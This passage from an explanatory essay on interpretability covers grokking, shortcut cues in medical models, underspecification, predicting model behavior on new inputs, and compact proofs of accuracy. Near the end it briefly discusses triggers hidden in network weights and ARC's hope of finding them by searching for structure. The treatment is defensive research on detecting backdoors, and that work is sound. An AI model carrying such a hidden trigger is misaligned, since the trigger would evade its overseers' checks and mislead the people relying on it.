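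Doctors had good reason to be alarmed by the asthma rule, but a mechanism can look odd and still be sound. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37.

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorized them and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues worked out that it had learned to add by rotation.

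A 12-hour clock shows the idea. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbors, 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock, score only slightly less, at 0.87. The network widens the gap by running several clocks at different speeds. On a clock that turns five times as fast, the neighbors are 150 degrees away and score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two clocks gives the right answer a total of 2 and its neighbors a total of 0.

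The real network used five speeds, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Apart from the weight on each speed, its score for a candidate answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right).$$

Every term equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Because 113 is prime, every term is below 1 for any other $c$. The method therefore always ranks the right answer first. There is also strong evidence that the network uses this method. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, while removing all the others reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%.

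The network's method should be judged against the definition of the sum, which it satisfies for every pair. Nobody learns to add with cosines, so the network would fail if a mechanism had to be one that a human would use, an assumption made in some of the papers in Bell and Wang's survey. A company that wanted the network to show schoolchildren how to work out a sum would have a different standard and could reasonably reject it.

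Sometimes a mechanism looks strange only because researchers have described it badly. Networks that learned to multiply on the same kind of clock seemed to use a dense jumble of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble appeared because researchers had analyzed the networks with a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication reveals a simple method, in which the networks multiply numbers by adding exponents. On a 7-hour clock, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5.

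Networks can also do the same job in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. If we accepted only one method, we would reject networks that always give the right answer.

### Who sets the standard

Medicine has no definition that settles every case, as arithmetic does. DeGrave and colleagues counted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart as likely shortcuts because radiologists don't routinely look there for Covid-19. That presumption is sensible, and patient positioning probably explains why the networks relied on those areas. But judging by where radiologists look can't rule out a sign of the disease that they haven't discovered.

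Experts are often more useful for explaining why a feature predicts the outcome than for approving or rejecting it on sight. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86, though lungs don't change suddenly at either age. The researchers suggest that retirement at around 65 may have altered people's insurance and how soon they sought care. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the second jump may be an accident of the data, which training on another sample could reveal. Whether a hospital should keep the jumps depends on which explanation is true and whether it still holds. A change in insurance rules could remove the first jump without any change in the disease.

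Some standards for judging a mechanism don't depend on how well it predicts. EU law once let insurers charge men and women different premiums if accurate data showed that sex affected the risk. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exemption in the Test-Achats case, making the practice unlawful even when the insurers' statistics were sound.

Removing a protected characteristic from the data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because other features can act as proxies for it. Under EU law, an apparently neutral criterion is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. American employment law has had a similar doctrine since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for better jobs.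 These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to job performance.

In such a case, an explanation of the model is only part of what is needed to judge whether it is acceptable. Suppose a lender's model refuses every applicant from one district and accepts everybody else. Of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group, 800 live in the district, and of 1,000 from another group, 200 do. The model therefore refuses 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, though ethnicity is not among its inputs. "The model uses only the district" is a complete and faithful explanation, and a court can use it to identify which criterion the lender has to justify. But the refusal rates also depend on where people live. If both groups were spread evenly across the city, the same model would refuse them equally often.

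To calculate those rates, the lender must know which applicants belong to which group, and privacy law often restricts collecting that data. In 2026 the EU widened the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Caruana recommends keeping sensitive features in a readable model during training, so that experts can see what the model has learned about them and then edit it. With images, developers can't simply leave such a feature out, because it isn't stored in a separate column. DeGrave and colleagues' networks could infer a patient's sex from the pixels of a chest X-ray.

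The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for how understandable a system is and how well it performs. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The maker of the marker classifier at hospitals A and B could explain its rule clearly in the instructions and still fall short on accuracy at hospital B. A highly accurate model that nobody could interpret might fail the transparency requirement instead. Neither article lists the features a model may use, so a developer has to consult medical knowledge, discrimination law and the rules for the particular product.

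Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products already covered by safety law, including medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far, on quality management. Developers therefore still have little official guidance on how much accuracy or transparency counts as appropriate.

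### Reliable cues that are not signs of disease

A cue may have worked at every hospital and be legal to use without being a sign of the disease. DeGrave gives an example in a 2021 article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school. A network might infer from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and raise its estimate of the chance of Covid-19, because the disease is more common in older patients. DeGrave calls this shortcut "not wrong per se" but objects that the association is unexpected and not transparent.

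The case for allowing it is strong. Doctors routinely take a patient's age into account, and they should. A model that ignored useful information would misdiagnose more people, and it would be hard to justify those mistakes to them on the grounds that the method was purer.

However, DeGrave's complaint about transparency has a practical basis, because a hidden cue can make a doctor count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of all patients have the disease and 20% of elderly ones do. An elderly patient's film shows no evidence in the lungs for or against the disease, but the network detects the patient's age and reports 20%. The doctor believes that the network looks only for disease in the lungs, so she treats the rise from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25, as evidence from the film. She already knows that the patient is elderly, so she starts from 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Applying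 the factor of 2.25 gives her 36%, when the correct answer is still 20%. She would avoid the mistake if she knew that the network had already counted age. Better still, developers could keep age out of the image model and add it in a separate step that everybody can see.

Disclosure helps less when the cue comes from the doctors' own decisions. Caruana and colleagues' model assigns a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a common blood test. They think this is because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy. The cue is useful for forecasting how many patients will die, but much less useful to the doctor who decided not to order the test, since the score partly reflects her own judgment. If a hospital used the score to decide who needs tests, a patient who needed this one could get a low score for not having had it, and the low score would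 then be a reason not to order it.

So besides checking whether a cue has been reliable, the hospital has to ask what has kept it reliable and whether using the model will interfere with that. Using a model to decide who gets tested, for example, changes what a missing test means, while using one to diagnose Covid-19 doesn't change how common the disease is among the elderly.

Using a cue can be unfair to the people it misclassifies, even if the cue will always be reliable. Imagine 100 men and 100 women whose films are too unclear to read, where 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the disease. A model that ignored sex could do no better than 50% on these patients. A model that called every man positive and every woman negative would be right 60% of the time, but it would miss all 40 sick women, while a coin toss would catch about half of them. We can't decide whether the extra accuracy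 justifies missing these women by collecting better data on the link between sex and the disease.

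## Predicting behavior on new inputs from the mechanism

A hospital that approves of a model's mechanism still has to decide whether the model will work on next year's patients. An ordinary test score is a weak guide, because two models from the same training process can have the same score and still treat unfamiliar inputs very differently. If researchers could distinguish such models in advance by examining their internals, an explanation could supply information that the score lacks. Researchers have tested this by predicting how models will behave on new inputs and then checking the predictions.

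### Equal scores, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies had the same design and settings and differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights.

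On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so they differed about 20 times as much. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score wouldn't have helped, because the two scores weren't clearly correlated. The spread also depended on how the photographs were changed. When the researchers altered the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

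Underspecification can also affect how much a model relies on a stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, differing only in their random seeds, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a version's choices and the share of women in different professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

This problem differs from the marker classifier's. At hospital A, the marker rule was more accurate than the lung-sign rule, so training favored it. If the two rules had been equally accurate, which one the hospital got could have depended on chance.

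A simple epidemic model shows how looking inside might help. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a patient stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

With $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, the rate is 0.2 per day. With $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, it is also 0.2, so both versions fit the early cases equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 4.5%. Anyone who reads the two parameters can tell which forecast a model will make long before the peak, but to know which forecast is right, they have to find out how long patients stay infectious.

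Underspecification also means that an engineer who understands how one copy of a classifier works can't assume a retrained copy works the same way, even if it gets the same score.

### Bracket strings that fit two rules

Neural networks don't have two labeled parameters that anyone can read off. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether their internals can nevertheless show which of two rules a network has learned. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets, using strings that fit either of two rules:

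- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could get every training string right with either rule. For example, "(())" satisfies both and "(()))" satisfies neither. The string "))((" satisfies the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but it breaks the nesting rule because it begins with unmatched closing brackets.

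The networks were Transformers, the type behind today's language models, with one to three layers. Li and colleagues varied the number of attention heads, the starting weights, the order of the data and the weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-back strings like those in training. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings like "))((" and recorded the share that each network rejected. A network would reject all of them if it followed the nesting rule and none if it followed the counting rule.

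The networks' answers fell into clusters. Sixty-six networks rejected none of the new strings, so they followed the counting rule exactly. Another 28 leaned toward nesting and rejected at least 90% of the strings, though only three rejected all of them. With all other settings fixed, changing the starting weights or the order of the data could change the share of strings a network rejected by more than 90 percentage points.

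The third cluster was unexpected. Its 18 networks accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They must have handled familiar strings differently, because on those this rule would accept half of the bad strings and score only about 75%. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. Consistent with this, all 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts.

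Someone could correctly explain how one of these 18 networks handles familiar strings and still be unable to predict what it would do with "))((", because another mechanism might take over on that input. This can happen even in a network small enough to train in minutes.

### Reading the rule from attention patterns

To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at how each attention head spreads its attention over the earlier brackets at the end of a string, where the network gives its answer. They searched for heads that attended differently to positions where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones. In "))((", the number of opening brackets minus closing ones runs −1, −2, −1, 0, so the first three positions meet this condition. A head that gave those positions 0.3 of its attention each and the last position 0.1 would separate the two groups.

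The counting rule needs only the final total, so a head that tracks the running total suggests that the network is checking nesting. A network counted as having such a depth-tracking head if one of its heads separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. The researchers could check this without showing the network any new strings.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a depth-tracking head rejected more than half of the new strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so its absence was much less informative than its presence. One-layer networks never had a depth-tracking head and never learned the nesting rule.

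A fairer test is to tune the method on some networks and evaluate it on others. The table gives the area under the curve for predicting whether an unseen network belongs to the nesting cluster. The attention statistics are 15 summary numbers fed to an ordinary classifier that was given no definition of nesting.

| Information used | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, new training settings |
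|---|---|---|
| Depth-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The middle column is awkward for interpretability, because someone who knew only the weight decay and the number of layers and heads could predict the rule better than someone who looked inside the network. The last column is more encouraging. When the settings were new, records of earlier networks became almost useless, while the internals still helped, though less than before. A company with a new kind of model is usually in this situation.

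The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions and share one design, differing essentially only in seed. One familiar sentence was "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", which becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, since these were the same word in every familiar sentence. They are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

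This time Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had one. The reported rates imply that 45 of those 59 favored the main auxiliary on new sentences, against 8 of the 20 without such a head. That difference is useful, but guessing "main auxiliary" for every network would have been right for 53 of the 79.

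The label on these heads is also doubtful. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary always comes first, so a head that attends to whichever auxiliary comes first would pass the same test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine might be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and no training text could show which. Only a response to "doctor" would suggest that the model is biased. The label on the depth-tracking heads is less doubtful, because a network using the counting rule would not need to track the running total.

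### Removing the patterns that made the prediction

Li and colleagues tested whether a depth-tracking head that predicts the nesting rule also helps carry it out. They forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the change often had a large effect on new strings. Across networks, the two effects correlated at only 0.24.

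A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but fail on new ones. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

The direction of the effect on new strings was stranger, because it depended on which of the two main types of depth-tracking head a network had. Violation-detecting heads attend to the positions where the closing brackets are ahead. Sign-matching heads do so only if the closing brackets are also ahead at the end of the string, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Both types were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. When the researchers flattened the attention, networks with violation-detecting heads followed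 the rule less well, as expected. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it better, so the sign-matching pattern had been hindering the rule even though it was more common in networks that followed it.

This result holds only when the researchers sort heads by their behavior on the new strings. The predictions used heads sorted by their behavior on familiar strings, and when the researchers grouped the networks that way, flattening the attention tended to reduce rule-following for both types. The two ways of sorting disagree because heads can change roles. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on new ones. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule without supporting it, but not that the heads behind the predictions worked against the rule.

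In the question-forming networks, the heads that attended to the main auxiliary predicted the rule to some extent, but removing them made almost no difference. The average change on new sentences was under one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

### Predicting whether a single answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found that the features with a causal role in a model's answers were the most reliable guide to its behavior on new inputs. They aimed to predict whether each of the model's answers was correct, and most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters.

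Their main method, counterfactual simulation, builds on the interchange interventions described earlier. It starts from a known algorithm for the task. For the sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, the algorithm has one intermediate result, the position (first or second) of the name that isn't repeated. The researchers take prompts that the model answers correctly and find where it stores this position. They can then check a new prompt as follows:

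1. Run the model and note its answer. Suppose the prompt is "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the museum. Li Bai decided to give a book to", with the names in Chinese characters. If the model answers "Du Fu", the position should be "second".
2. Copy the activations that are supposed to hold the position.
3. Insert them into the model's runs on familiar prompts that it answered correctly, such as one about Mary and John in which the right answer was "Mary".
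4. Count how often the model now names the second person instead.

With $k$ familiar prompts, the score for the new answer is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts}}{k}.$$

If 19 of 20 swaps work, the score is 0.95, and the model probably reached "Du Fu" by its usual mechanism. If only 11 work, what the model stored isn't a clean "second", and the answer is more likely to be wrong. Computing the score doesn't require examples of wrong answers, which are scarce when a model is usually right.

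However, it assumes that if the model stored a usable position, that is a sign the position is correct. The swaps show only whether it is usable. If the expected position were inferred from the model's own answer, a model that stored "first" just as cleanly and answered "Li Bai" would also pass.

The second method, value probing, takes less computation. The researchers train a simple classifier to tell "first" from "second" using the stored activations from familiar prompts. On a new prompt, they use the classifier's confidence as the score. They expect a correct answer if it gives "second" a probability of 0.98, but a mistake if the probability is 0.55, because the stored value is then close to the boundary between the two positions.

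Huang and colleagues tried both methods on five tasks with two changes to each, such as typing errors, another language or a distracting option. They compared the methods with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the words of its answer. They also compared them with an ordinary probe, a classifier that learns to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last word of the prompt. Each test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

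The table shows one change for each task. Each cell gives the area under the curve on familiar prompts, then on changed ones. For methods with several versions, the table gives the best result found.

| Task | Change | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency sign | 0.804, 0.631 | 0.955, 0.627 | 0.907, 0.856 |
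| Name the person not repeated | Chinese names | 0.935, 0.767 | 0.822, 0.607 | 0.999, 0.997 |
| Give a city's country | Both worked examples from Suriname | 0.836, 0.739 | 0.895, 0.858 | 0.924, 0.931 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 0.810, 0.770 | 0.804, 0.694 | 0.785, 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.682, 0.739 | 0.940, 0.648 | 0.919, 0.772 |

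On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation had no general advantage. The probe did better on prices and Harry Potter, and the model's own confidence did better on exam questions. Simulation's advantage appeared when the prompts changed. When the price prompts used a new currency sign, the probe dropped from 0.955 to 0.627, while simulation dropped only from 0.907 to 0.856. Simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average area under the curve by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

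So far, simulation works best on tasks where people have little need for it. It was almost perfect on the names task, but a short program could find the right answer there without a language model. Nobody has such a program for exam questions in law and algebra. On those questions, the researchers knew only how the model selects an option once it has worked out the answer, and simulation did just 0.04 better than the model's confidence.

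Features that scored higher on interchange interventions were usually better at predicting whether the model's answer was right. But some early-layer features had strong, predictable effects on the answer and still predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. An engineer can therefore have a well-tested explanation of one step and learn little from it about later errors.

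### Why both results can be right

Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole network would follow by comparing it with other networks. A feature can be useful for this if it accompanies the rule, even if it doesn't cause the network to follow it. Huang and colleagues predicted whether individual answers from one network would be correct. They wanted to know whether the network's usual method had worked each time, so it helped to look at the parts that carry out the method.

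Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, warn against using one kind of evidence to support another kind of claim. Finding that two things occur together doesn't show that changing one would change the other. By that standard, the bracket experiments support the claim that networks with depth-tracking heads usually follow the nesting rule, but don't by themselves support the claim that the heads cause them to follow it. The same caution applies to counterfactual simulation, which uses interventions to calculate a score, because the link between a high score and a correct answer is still a correlation measured on particular prompts.

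Each result also depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The new bracket strings were chosen to show which of two rules the network had learned, since the two had always given the same answers before. Huang and colleagues defined a shift as a change that leaves the correct method the same. A price of 12 is between 10 and 15 in any currency, so whether the model keeps getting the right answer depends only on whether it keeps using the right method.

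At hospital B, the marker classifier's mechanism stayed the same but markers no longer went with the disease, which differs from both kinds of shift. If engineers applied counterfactual simulation there, every swap would work and every diagnosis would get a high score, although half the diagnoses would be wrong.

The methods also have different requirements. Li and colleagues needed hundreds of networks with known behavior to learn what depth-tracking heads predict, and nobody can afford that many of the largest language models. Huang and colleagues needed only one network, but they had to know much of its mechanism already.

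### Predictions under shift in 2026

Several papers from 2026 also find that internals are most useful when conditions change. *Tri-Info* (2026) predicts when a robot's control system is about to fail. Under familiar conditions, it scored between 0.876 and 0.897 whether it used the system's internal activations or only the robot's visible movements. Under changed conditions, it scored 0.865 with the internals and 0.794 without them. Using eight signals instead of three barely changed the score under familiar conditions but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.74 under changed conditions.

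*The Objective Decides* (2026) distinguishes information that a model contains from information that it uses. It tests twelve models on a task with a shortcut. In all twelve, a probe could find the quantity that the models should have relied on, so anyone relying on the probe would have approved every model. A measure of whether the models used the quantity separated them into two groups of six. The six that used it scored 100% on shifted data, and the six that relied on the shortcut averaged 14%. Across the twelve, the measure correlated with shifted accuracy at 0.97. That correlation mostly reflects the gap between the two groups, so it doesn't show that the measure can rank models by how much they use the quantity.

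A warning sign inside a model tends to be more informative than the absence of one. *From Hybrid Mechanistic–Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) computes a number from a model's first layer that indicates gaps in what the model has learned, without needing labels for unfamiliar examples. Models with a gap averaged 39% accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, and models without one averaged 69%. Even the second group did far worse than on familiar inputs, so according to the paper, a value of zero, which indicates no gap, doesn't certify a model as robust.

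*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the same asymmetry. It compares the circuits, or working parts, that a model uses for each class on two sets of data. Circuit drift means that the circuit for a class changes between the two sets, and circuit entanglement means that circuits for different classes become too similar. The paper proves that, in the limit, a model that generalizes will avoid both problems. Finding either one is therefore a reason to doubt that the model will generalize, but finding neither doesn't guarantee that it will, as the marker classifier shows.

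Researchers can check more directly whether a circuit stays the same when the inputs change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) searches for the circuit behind an ImageNet class, searches again on shifted pictures of the same class, and measures how much the two results overlap. The overlap was generally higher than with earlier methods, except on ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous pictures, where it varied widely from class to class.

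The most demanding public test so far uses olympiad mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives competitors a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle, and asks them to predict whether the model will still be right on the changed versions. An answer counts as fragile if the model gets most of the changed versions wrong. The researchers can generate as many versions as they like from a symbolic solution, so they can label answers without relying on anyone's opinion of the model's reasoning.

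Their first results show how hard this is. On an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe on its activations reached 58% accuracy and a method based on its uncertainty while reasoning reached 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The probe's accuracy varied by about 7.5 points between rounds of testing, nearly its whole advantage over guessing. The rules let competitors use any signal, including the probabilities the model assigns to words, so an entry could win without including an explanation. The organizers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

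### When a correct prediction shows understanding

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call for a science of AI training in *Position* and argue that the field should judge its theories by what they predict. One of their examples comes from Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimeters long. He predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

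Darwin's prediction was impressive because nobody without a theory of pollination would have made it. An explanation of a model should likewise be tested on predictions that people wouldn't make without it. If a classifier got 80% of last month's films right and an engineer uses an explanation to predict that it will get 80% right next month, her success doesn't support the explanation, because she could have made the same prediction from last month's score. But if she predicts that the classifier will call a sports car a horse when someone pastes a small tag in the corner of the image, a correct prediction is strong evidence that she has found something real about how the classifier works, because nobody would guess that from its average score.

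Some of the results above do poorly by this standard. The depth-tracking heads predicted the rules of unseen bracket networks fairly well, but the training settings did better as long as they were familiar, and 15 attention statistics did slightly better in both tests. Biderman and colleagues accept that accurate prediction isn't enough for understanding, because someone can fit a curve to past results without knowing why it works. That may not matter to a hospital that only wants a forecast, but it should if the forecast has to hold for a new type of model, since a curve fitted to old models gives no reason to expect that it will.

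Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An engineer can write down her predictions of the model's output on 100 new inputs before running it, and ask a colleague who has seen only its past answers to do the same. If she gets 90 right, the explanation has added very little if the colleague gets 88, but a lot if the colleague gets 60.

This comparison is informative only if the inputs distinguish between the possible rules. Testing more ordinary bracket strings would never have distinguished a network that counts brackets from one that checks nesting. The researchers needed strings like "))((", which they could write because they had designed both rules. Nobody has a complete list of the rules a large language model might have learned, so researchers may not know which inputs to test.

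## Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers who don't know which inputs to test can sometimes prove something about all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small networks to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Unlike a statistical certificate, a valid proof has no chance of being wrong. The researchers assume the worst about every way in which the network departs from the explanation, so a bad explanation leads to a low bound, but one that still holds.

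### Finding the largest of four numbers

Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the sequences. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy on all the sequences.

The networks are Transformers with one layer and one attention head, and they all use much the same mechanism. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, the 41 gets a little over three quarters of the weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

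A proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes the weights of a network $M$ and calculates a number. The other is a written argument that for any network with this design, the number can't exceed the true accuracy:

$$C(M) \le \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[M(x) = \max(x)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ gives every sequence $x$ the same probability. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the arithmetic needed to run the program, since anyone who checks the proof has to repeat that arithmetic. They don't count the time they spent studying the network. Their argument treats the weights as exact numbers, although computers round them, and they leave this gap for later work.

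### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The simplest program runs the network on every sequence. This brute-force proof needs no understanding of the network and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the attention head outputs a weighted average. For example, the network must be right on the sequence 12, 40, 3, 25 if it is right on every sequence that has 40 as its largest number, ends in 25, and contains either 12 or 3 elsewhere but not both. This is because a mixture of 12 and 3 can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The researchers therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and they assume the worst-case order. This "cubic" proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy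 of 95.3%.

To shorten the proof further, the researchers have to use more of the mechanism. Since a number's attention weight depends almost entirely on its size, they can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group. The best of these "sub-cubic" proofs takes about $2^{21}$ operations and guarantees 70.2% accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants, some of which guarantee practically nothing. With the brute-force and cubic proofs, that makes 102 strategies.

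Much of the loss comes from bounding parts of the network separately. Suppose two parts both add to the right answer's lead over the other answers. The first part adds 10 and the second adds 0 when the largest number is 40, and the reverse happens when it is 41. The lead is always 10, but adding each part's worst case gives a bound of 0. One remedy is to work out the second part's average contribution for each largest number and add it to the first part before taking any worst case. Without this step, the 70.2% bound falls to 34.9%.

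The researchers also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. Each row of the table gives averages over 151 networks. Except in the first row, the true accuracy is an estimate, because nobody could run every sequence.

| Numbers in the sequence | True accuracy | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Best sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
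| 5 | 99.9% | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 99.5% | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes. The same proof strategy worked at every length, but the guarantee weakened as the sequences got longer.

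The bounds also help measure how good an explanation is. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the network's attention pattern with a simplified version in which only the size of a number matters. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be higher for networks closer to this simplification.

### Structureless errors

An explanation leaves out many small numbers in the network that seem to do nothing. To prove a bound, researchers have to show that these numbers really do nothing, even in combination. Gross and colleagues call them structureless errors and say that the way they compound is a key obstacle to short proofs.

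Suppose each unit in a layer adds up 10,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are independent, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1, but if every term had the same sign, it would be 100. After three such layers, the typical error is still around 1, but someone who assumes the worst case at each layer has to allow for an error of a million. No one could prove that a network works while allowing for an error that large, even if its real errors are tiny.

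The networks that find the largest number ran into a similar problem. Their attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the result is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. But when the researchers simplified the matrices one at a time and assumed the worst about how the remainders would combine, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

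They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices and looking at the result. Jason Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that this is practical when there is nothing between the matrices. But most networks have non-linear steps in between, which act differently on different inputs. Working through all the possibilities can then take about as much compute as running the network on every input.

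ARC, the Alignment Research Center, funded Gross and colleagues' work but doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that mathematicians often can't prove a lack of structure even when nobody doubts it. The digits of π look random, so people expect a tenth of them to be 0, but nobody has proved it. ARC would like to reason about networks without proof, by assuming that the unexplained parts of a network are unrelated until somebody finds a pattern in them. For the networks that find the largest number, this approach produced estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

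Such an estimate can be wrong, however, if there is a pattern that nobody has found. This matters little for ordinary noise but a great deal if someone has hidden a trigger in the weights, since the trigger is such a pattern. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly for structure, including during training.

### From attention to other networks

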